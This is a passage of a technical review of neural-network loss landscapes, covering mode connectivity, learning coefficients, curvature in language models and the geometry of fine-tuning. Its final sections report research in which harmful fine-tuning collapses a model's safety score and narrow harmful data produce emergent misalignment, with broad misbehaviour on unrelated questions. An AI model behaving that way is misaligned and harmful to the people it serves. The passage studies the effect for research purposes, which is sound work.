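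*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 20-layer ResNet, and with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, and measured the curvature along each line as well as the loss. When the copies separated early, the loss varied by a larger factor along the line than the curvature did. When they separated late, the loss was nearly constant and the curvature varied more. The trend was the same on both data sets. Since the noise of small batches pushes training towards flatter regions, a change in curvature might keep training in one place even where the loss doesn't rise.

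### Reordering the hidden units

Some barriers arise only because two networks store the same units in a different order. For example, networks A and B can both fit the earlier three-point data set exactly with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where A's two units have input weights 1 and −1 and B's have −1 and 1. Halfway between them, both input weights are zero and the network outputs 0 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 2/3, three times that of the best constant. Swapping B's two units turns it into A, which removes the barrier.

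The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits, so two independent runs have practically no chance of arriving at the same order. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, after reordering, nearly all the solutions stochastic gradient descent finds lie in a single basin. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested this with three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's. They reported the first straight path with zero loss barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but also gave a counterexample to the single-basin conjecture.

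The conditions were favourable, because the networks in *Mode Combinability* (2023) were 16 or 32 times wider than usual and used layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each example. Width and rescaling help partly because averaging two solutions shrinks the weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) found that in independently trained solutions the weights of each layer average about zero and have nearly the same variance. If two such sets of weights are unrelated, their midpoint has half the variance, so a typical weight is 71% as large, and ten such layers pass on about 3% of the signal. Matching the units makes the two sets more alike, but not identical. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts that Keller Jordan and colleagues still saw the variance of the activations collapse after matching, and that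 restoring it repaired the averaged network. Their repair also works for networks trained with batch normalisation or without normalisation.

The matching is approximate. Git Re-Basin works on one layer at a time, and *C²M³* (2024) found that matching network A to B, B to C and C back to A leaves A in a different basin from the one it started in. So a barrier that remains after matching may reflect a poor match rather than a real separation.

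### Solutions that use different cues

A network can often fit the same data set in more than one way. In many photograph collections the background is correlated with the object, so a network can recognise a cow by its shape or by the grass. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether these two kinds of solution are connected.

They created the choice artificially by adding a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 images at a position that depended on the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained on plain images ignored it. Both did well on images with the box. To check what each network used, they tested it on images with no box, with the box in a random place, and with the box left in place but the picture underneath replaced. Two networks count as mechanistically similar if the same changes leave their performance unaffected.

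A quadratic low-loss path was easy to find between a ResNet-18 that relied on the box and one that didn't, but a straight one was not, even after the units were reordered. The network has to change what it relies on at some point along the quadratic path, so networks on the path do equally well on the original images but behave differently on the altered ones. These separate regions come from the data, because a network that relies on the box isn't a good solution on images without it.

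Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions with no linear connection, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons, must use different mechanisms. They proved this for a simplified case with one hidden layer, and tested it by taking networks trained on images containing a box and fine-tuning them on clean images. At small and medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting points, and they still relied on the box. Large learning rates produced a loss barrier, and the networks stopped relying on the box.

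They then turned the idea into a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It adds a term to the loss that creates a barrier on the line back to the original network, and another that makes the network's internal features similar with and without the box. These are the test accuracies of a ResNet-18 whose original training set had boxes in 60% of the images, after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean ones:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
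|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the usual place, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

In the last row, a network that ignores the box should score about 10%, the rate for guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning left the network relying on the box, but moving it across a loss barrier removed that reliance.

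Lubana and colleagues make their conjecture in one direction only, and accept that solutions with different mechanisms can be linearly connected. In a linear model, for instance, the average of any two exact solutions is also an exact solution. For separately trained networks, the test also depends on how well the units were matched, and the networks Lubana and colleagues used were not as wide as those for which Git Re-Basin reached zero barriers. I put more weight on the fine-tuning results, because the two networks in those experiments share a starting point.

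### Changing the data set and the architecture

Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (*Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, 2023) varied the network, the optimiser and the data separately. They trained pairs of networks from the same random weights on differently shuffled and distorted data. They defined the barrier as the rise in error rate along the straight line between the two networks' trained weights.

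On MNIST, linear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent stayed connected at up to eight layers, with barriers below 0.1 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.01. With Adam, the barrier was 74 points for eight-layer networks at the usual learning rate of 0.001, while for four-layer networks it was 48 points at 0.005 but only 0.07 at 0.001. All of these networks can compute only linear functions, so a large barrier by itself is weak evidence that two networks have learned different things.

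Solutions for ReLU networks with one hidden layer also stayed connected under stochastic gradient descent, so these networks were a good baseline for testing changes to the architecture. Limiting each hidden unit to a small patch of the image did not raise the loss barrier between solutions. Sharing the same weights across all patches, as a convolutional network does, did raise it, and so did replacing the layer with attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions.

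To test the effect of the data, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and found larger barriers on harder data sets. They divided each barrier by the networks' average test accuracy, because losing two points matters more for a network that scores 25% than for one that scores 98%. But this division makes a two-point barrier about four times as large for the 25% network as for the 98% one, so part of the trend may come from the measure. The data sets also differ in image size and number of classes. The convolution and attention tests used MNIST, so they don't show whether sharing weights is more harmful on harder images.

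### How much room there is around a solution

A path has no width, so finding one reveals little about how many good settings there are. Bae and Jeong measured this directly in the experiment with interwoven labels described at the start. To control how mixed the labels were, they linked each of the 512 points to its near neighbours. They then repeatedly picked two points with opposite labels and swapped the labels with a probability that depended on how many neighbours would have matching labels afterwards. A strong preference for matching labels produced large patches of a single label, and a weak one left the labels mixed. They tested 18 strengths of preference, with 60 data sets for each.

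They measure mixing as the fraction of a point's nearest neighbours that have the other label, averaged over all points and over neighbourhoods of 1 to 22 points. They divide this by the value expected if the labels were shuffled at random, so random labels score about 1 and well-separated classes score close to 0.

For each data set, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 48 tanh units until they had ten that classified every point correctly. The local entropy around such a solution is

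φ(r) = (1/P) · log( average of exp(−100·L) over all weight settings at distance r )

where P is the number of parameters, 2,545, and L includes a small penalty on large weights. The distance r is the root-mean-square change per weight, so r = 1 means that a typical weight has moved by 1. A setting whose loss is 0.01 higher counts about 37% as much. Because of the division by P, small differences in φ stand for enormous differences in volume. A drop of 0.01 means that the low-loss share of the settings at that distance has shrunk by a factor of about 10¹¹.

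Random sampling can't estimate this average, since almost every random direction leads to a high loss and the few good ones dominate the result. Bae and Jeong used sequential Monte Carlo. They drew a population of directions almost without regard to the loss, then increased the loss's influence in small stages. At each stage they reweighted the directions, replaced poor ones with copies of good ones if a few held most of the total weight, and moved them all slightly at random. Multiplying the average reweighting factors from all the stages gives the final estimate. They tested the method on a single-layer model for which statistical physics gives the answer in the limit of many parameters, and the estimates approached that answer as the model grew from 40 to 320 parameters.

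Mixed labels made the share of low-loss settings shrink faster only close to the solution. Further out, the share fell slowly, at nearly the same rate for all the data sets. At distance 1, the settings that still counted as low-loss classified 59.8% of the training points correctly for the most mixed labels and about 93% for the least mixed, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bae and Jeong repeated the experiment with a network of 2,461 parameters, trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Each data set had 512 images. They kept the images the same and flipped each label with a probability between 0 and 0.5. As this probability increased, the low-loss share fell more sharply, and the drop occurred closer to the solution. At the highest noise levels, the share then rose again over a range of intermediate distances, which never happened with correctly labelled digits.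 Theoretical work often uses random labels as a simplification, but this result suggests that they produce a different kind of landscape, not just a harder version of the ordinary one.

They also compared 12 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, chosen to cover the whole range of mixing. The settings at distance 1 were 97.9% accurate for 0 and 1, the easiest pair, and 89.3% accurate for 4 and 9, the most mixed pair. Several pairs in between overlapped or came out in the wrong order. Changing the pair also changes the images, so this is weaker evidence than the label flipping.

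The Hessian at the solution can't account for these curves. If the loss rose as a quadratic bowl with equal curvature in every direction, the slope of φ divided by r would be constant. With unequal curvatures, the size of this ratio could only fall with distance, because the flatter directions would make up more and more of the average. In the measurements, it rose at first, and more steeply for more mixed labels. So the surface gets steeper away from the solution in a way that measuring sharpness at the solution would not detect. Bae and Jeong suggest that on a mixed data set many examples start to be misclassified at about the same distance, but they haven't tested this.

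All of the networks were small and had the same two-layer design, so the study shows the effect of the data but not of the architecture. Bae and Jeong propose a comparison that would keep the data fixed and change the architecture, for example by adding shortcut connections.

### The learning coefficient

Local entropy needs a chosen distance. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings compute the same function, asks instead how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered towards the minimum. If V(ε) is the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it, then for small ε

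V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. When λ is smaller, the region of good solutions keeps more of its volume as the loss threshold falls.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area π·ε, so λ = 1. Levine (2026) works through the loss w₁²·w₂² in *Math for AI safety*. Its low-loss region is a cross-shaped strip along both axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region's area is 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

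| Threshold ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²·w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each time the loss threshold is cut a hundredfold, the area of the disc shrinks a hundredfold, but the area of the cross shrinks only six- or sevenfold. In simple cases, the learning coefficient λ can be calculated by adding up a contribution from each direction. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that a direction adds ½ to λ if the loss rises as a square along it, ¼ if the loss rises as a fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't change.

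The two-weight network has a coefficient of ½ on both data sets, because on each the loss rises in only one direction across a line of solutions. On data set B, the loss above its minimum is ½·w₁²·w₂², so the origin has multiplicity 2, while every solution on data set A has multiplicity 1. The labels therefore change only the logarithmic factor here.

With two inputs, the labels change the exponent λ too. Take the network f(x) = (u₁·x₁ + u₂·x₂)·v and the inputs (4, 0) and (0, 1) from the discussion of sharpness. With labels 2 and 0, a solution must satisfy both u₁·v = ½ and u₂·v = 0, so λ = 1. If both labels are 0, any u₁ and u₂ give a solution when v = 0, and λ falls to ½. Without v, the model is a single layer, and λ is 1 for any labels. The data can therefore change λ here only because the architecture has a second layer. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *The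 Local Learning Coefficient* that λ depends on the data distribution, and *Patterning* (2026) adds that changing this distribution changes λ at each minimum.

Unlike sharpness, λ does not change under the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used in their objection. Lau and colleagues proved that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, and in the two-weight network it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But λ does not measure how steep the valley is. Multiplying the loss by 100 changes the constant c but not λ, so two data sets can have the same λ and still differ in the way that Bae and Jeong measured.

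The coefficient λ determines the approximate error of Bayesian prediction, which averages predictions over all weight settings according to how well they fit. Watanabe proved that with n examples, the expected error of this average exceeds the unavoidable error by about λ/n. In an ordinary model with d parameters and a single best setting, λ is d/2. Levine describes it as an open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

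### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, they take small gradient steps with added random noise, while a pull of strength γ draws the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

In a quadratic direction with no pull, the noise raises the average loss by ½·(log n)/n, which contributes the expected ½.

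The estimates were accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the true coefficient. No true value is available for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss did not distinguish most of these runs because it reached zero in them. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models that are otherwise alike.

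The pull is the estimate's main weakness. A direction with curvature μ contributes ½·s/(s + γ), where s is μ·n/log n. With 50,000 examples and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.49, but one with curvature 0.001 contributes only 0.02, although the definition counts both as ½. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the pull outweighed the small curvatures and the estimate could no longer be used to distinguish an ordinary minimum from a degenerate one. If the pull is too weak, the samples move into neighbouring minima (*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, 2025).

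The definition also concerns a threshold that shrinks to zero around an exact minimum of the population loss, whereas the samples lie at a finite distance from trained weights that may not be at a minimum. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, propose measuring the local volume itself. Their method works away from minima and needs only a few samples, but the sampling method can take many passes through the data to converge.

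## Does this picture hold for large language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far were image classifiers or had only a few thousand weights. Language models differ from these networks in ways that could change the loss surface. They can have hundreds of billions of weights, their classes are the tokens of a vocabulary, and they train on most of their text only once, so their training loss stays far from zero. Since 2025 several groups have measured curvature in language models, mostly ones with 40 million to 800 million weights.

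### A cheaper measure of curvature

Hessian-vector products are hard to compute in large training runs, partly because fast attention software often lacks the second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, studied a substitute called critical sharpness, which needs only values of the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss. They find η_c by doubling or halving a trial rate until they have bracketed it, then bisecting, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss in total.

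For gradient descent on a locally quadratic surface, critical sharpness is the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. If the curvatures are 100 and 1 and the gradient points equally along both directions, the average is 50.5. If the gradient's component along the steep direction is a tenth of the other, the average is about 2. Critical sharpness can therefore be low even when one direction is steep, if the gradient has only a small component along it. When Kalra and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 using the full data set at each step, critical sharpness stayed almost constant early on while the true sharpness climbed. With small batches, both rose from the start.

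### Does sharpness rise during pretraining?

In language models, sharpness seems to fall early in training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 and 170 million weights on educational web pages (*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*). Sharpness was very low at the random starting weights, jumped after the first update and then dropped steeply. When they raised the learning rate to its peak within 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled, which may explain why practitioners raise it slowly.

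Kalra and colleagues saw a similar early fall in critical sharpness in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a model with seven billion weights. Critical sharpness then rose through the rest of pretraining on four trillion tokens, and through a further 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. They call this the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale. But the learning rate was falling for nearly the whole run, which raises the ceiling on sharpness. In their smaller runs, sharpness fell while the learning rate rose, stayed level while it was constant, and rose when it decayed. The OLMo-2 result therefore shows that sharpness rises when the ceiling rises, but not how far the text alone would raise it. Yoo and colleagues' measure of data difficulty predicts how far the data raises sharpness in small networks, but it has not been tested on language models.

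Cai and colleagues tested whether training was at the edge of stability at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, added enough upward curvature to cancel the most negative eigenvalue, and simulated training at learning rates around the one actually used. In one example the simulation stayed stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Many checkpoints were this close to the limit. Training left the edge after a large cut in the learning rate, or when the batch size was below a threshold.

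That threshold varied with the text. Of five data sets, FineWeb, a general web collection, had the highest threshold, and OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, had the lowest. For data sets with a higher threshold, batches could also be larger before the final loss got worse. Five data sets are weak evidence for a correlation, but this is one of the few experiments in which researchers kept the training recipe similar, changed the text and measured a property tied to curvature.

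In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. They varied the learning rate and batch size together for a model with 150 million weights. With batches of 1 or 64 text sequences, the stability limit depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and training was within a factor of two of that limit. With batches of 1,024, the limit depended only on the learning rate. They suspect that Cai and colleagues' simulations, which ran for at most 50 steps, processed too little text at small batch sizes to reveal the instability. This seems plausible, though Meterez and colleagues got a clear result only after discarding the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature.

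They also measured how long the loss surface stays close to a quadratic bowl. From ten checkpoints, they continued training on a quadratic approximation built from the Gauss-Newton term and compared the fall in loss with that of the real run. When they started 10% of the way through training, the approximation was accurate for at most 0.3% of the run. When they started at 90%, it was accurate for 8.4% to 10% of the run, and 10% was the longest they tried.

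### One outlier per token?

In image classifiers, the number of outliers in the Hessian's spectrum is often close to the number of classes. The language-model equivalent would be one outlier per token in the vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues looked for this using 1,200 Lanczos steps and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With small and medium batches, the spectrum split into a head and a tail near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the output layer, which has one row of weights per token. With the largest batches the split disappeared, which they attribute to Adam's rescaling.

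The tail followed a power law whose exponent did not depend on the batch size or on that rescaling. For the Gauss-Newton term, an eigenvalue ten times further down the ranking was about nine times smaller. The data may still determine these exponents, since every run used the same web text. We can't use the size of the head to separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, for the same reason as in Sagun and colleagues' experiment with clusters. None of these studies repeated Papyan's test of subtracting class averages to see whether the head disappears.

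The evidence is much thinner for the largest models. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, but spurious copies of eigenvalues appeared after ten Lanczos steps. Granziol and Juarev also used ten steps for OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model, on passages of 64 tokens. Ten steps give at most ten eigenvalue estimates per starting vector, far too few to show whether there is a group of outliers as large as the vocabulary. Granziol and Juarev found large negative eigenvalues in the OpenAI model and took these as a sign that it had not memorised the text, but they call the plot only indicative because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model whose training text is public, they saw isolated outliers, and using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum.

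Studies also disagree about the size of the negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found that after the warm-up, the most negative curvature was less than a tenth as large as the most positive. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Both groups rescaled the Hessian by Adam's step sizes. Meterez and colleagues suggest that some hidden units almost never switch on, so Adam divides their curvature by nearly zero. Cai and colleagues trained with weight decay and Meterez and colleagues trained without it, which may explain part of the difference.

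### Flat in most directions, steep in a few

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted test scores instead of the loss around three trained models with seven to eight billion weights each. The scores covered general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Along random directions, each score stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight leaves the safety score intact along over 90% of random directions. Along the worst direction they could find, every score collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

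The basin's floor is flat partly because test answers are scored as right or wrong, so small changes in the model's probabilities don't affect the score. When Chen and colleagues plotted likelihoods instead, the surface was smooth. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because models inside the basin often worded their answers differently and still got them right.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any movement of the weights, including the worst. Suppose a model scores p on average after random noise of size σ is added to every weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance d, the noisy model still scores at least

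Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9 for the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B. With these values, the guarantee drops to 50% at d ≈ 0.004. Yet the random noise itself has a length of about 250 in a model of seven billion weights, so a harmless random move can be some 65,000 times longer than the move the theorem covers. A single step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 shifts each weight by roughly that amount, a total distance of about 0.8. The guarantee is therefore too weak to cover ordinary fine-tuning.

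Pretraining widens the basin, and larger models have more pronounced basins. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights had a smooth surface more like those of small networks. Later training for safety, mathematics or coding produced basins near the basin for general ability. The coding basin was smaller than the general one in Llama and Qwen, as was the safety basin in Mistral. Adding noise to the weights throughout pretraining also widened the basin of a 127-million-weight model, which then lost less ability during fine-tuning.

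*Neural Thickets* (2026) makes the stronger claim that good solutions for particular tasks are common around the weights of large pretrained models. In a family of Qwen-2.5 models, random changes to the weights improved task scores more often in larger models. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) casts doubt on whether such results reflect the geometry around the weights. It created variants of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by adding fixed random biases to the model's output scores, without changing its weights, and combined the best variants by voting. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when the variants came from changing the weights. Much of the gain may therefore come from selecting and voting among varied outputs, though the paper doesn't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

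### Stages of learning

The learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks, can also change during training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked it in a two-layer language model with about three million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped changing.

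The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest n·L + λ·log n, for n examples, loss L and learning coefficient λ. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.1 higher than another but a learning coefficient 10 lower. The first is preferred up to about 650 examples and the second beyond that, so more data can cause a sudden switch to a more accurate and more complex solution.

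The method divided training into five stages, most of which coincided with a change in what the model could do. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second, common longer phrases. Induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, formed over the next two. Similar stages appeared in runs with other random starts. In a companion experiment on artificial regression problems, statistics of the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between stages.

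A model in mid-training isn't at a minimum, but the estimates were stable when the sampler stayed close enough to the current weights. Hoogland and colleagues did not change the training text to see whether the stages moved, so the evidence linking data to stages is less direct than in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, where the strength of each pattern determines when the network learns it.

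### Responses to a small change in the data

Related work measures how a model would respond to slightly different data. *Structural Inference* (2025) averages some quantity, usually one that describes a single component of the network, over sampled weights near the trained ones. It defines a susceptibility as the rate at which this average changes as one mixes a little of another data set into the original. The paper relates the quantity to a learning coefficient refined to that component, so the susceptibility acts as a rate of change of the coefficient.

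The rate at which a quantity changes as data set B is mixed into data set A equals −n times the covariance between that quantity and the loss on B minus the loss on A, so computing it doesn't require a second training run. For example, the single-weight network f(x) = w·x has loss ½(w − 1)² on A and ½(w² + 1) on B, so the difference is w. Sampling around w = 1 with n examples gives w a variance of 1/n, so w changes at a rate of −n · (1/n) = −1. This is correct because mixing in a share h of B moves the best weight to 1 − h.

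*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied this method to a model with three million weights and 16 attention heads, which gives 16 numbers, one per head, for each token in its context. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), researchers who broke the table of these responses into its main patterns found that repeated sequences in the text lined up with the heads that carry out induction. This ties a feature of the data to a part of the network more closely than a Hessian spectrum does. However, the method predicts only the response to a small change, and *Towards Spectroscopy* describes the established results as limited to very small models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out that the method is harder to check on large models, because a pretrained model has no independently known mechanism to compare against.

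### Fine-tuning data and the pretrained basin

Fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that data affect the loss landscape at scale, because researchers can start from one set of weights and change only the examples. Kalra and colleagues computed updates to the pretrained OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematics and the original web text. They then measured how far each update could go before it raised the loss on the web text or on other tasks, and converted this distance into a relative critical sharpness.

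When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for web text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks, so even a small step would damage the model's general predictions. Adding web text lowered this sharpness, but when the mixture was almost all web text, the sharpness rose for the mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, where the model could take the largest step without harming any of the tasks.

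Kalra and colleagues then fine-tuned on one billion tokens at different mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model out of the pretrained basin. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were best preserved when the model stayed in that basin. The best compromise was about 60% web text at a learning rate of 0.00003. The curvature measurement used only the first step away from the starting weights, so its close agreement with the longer runs is encouraging, but this result comes from one model and one kind of specialised data.

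Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B, scaling each to the same length as their random directions. The surface looked as flat towards the developers' own fine-tuned version as it did in random directions. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions that differs more from the original data, gave a narrower basin. After ten steps of training on harmful examples, the safety score collapsed along the fine-tuning direction, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. A basin that is wide in random directions therefore doesn't protect a model from training data that move it in a direction where performance drops steeply.

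### When narrow data change broad behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also misbehaves on unrelated questions. The loss landscape for these examples seems to contain two kinds of solution, one that misbehaves only on the narrow task and one that misbehaves broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other minima by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and behaved better on other questions. The broad solution may be easier to reach, but a search over schedules covers only a few of the possible routes.

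The starting model also matters. Zhang and colleagues could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from how the model had processed those questions before fine-tuning. Some of the broad behaviour may therefore reflect structure the model learned in pretraining, which the narrow fine-tuning examples only bring out.

It is unclear how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as present across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changes only a minimal add-on to the weights, but says that its cause remains contested. It also notes that measurements of the effect change considerably when a different judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the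 good and bad answers differed in length. With lengths matched, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Testing whether the broad solution is more stable would require a broad model and a narrow model that fit the narrow data equally well. One could then add the same amount of noise to both and compare how much the loss rises, or continue training both on the narrow data and see whether either drifts towards the other. Zhang and colleagues' search did not produce such a narrow model. One could also compare the two models' learning coefficients, unless the sampler's pull dominates the estimates, as it did in the study of persona subspaces mentioned earlier.
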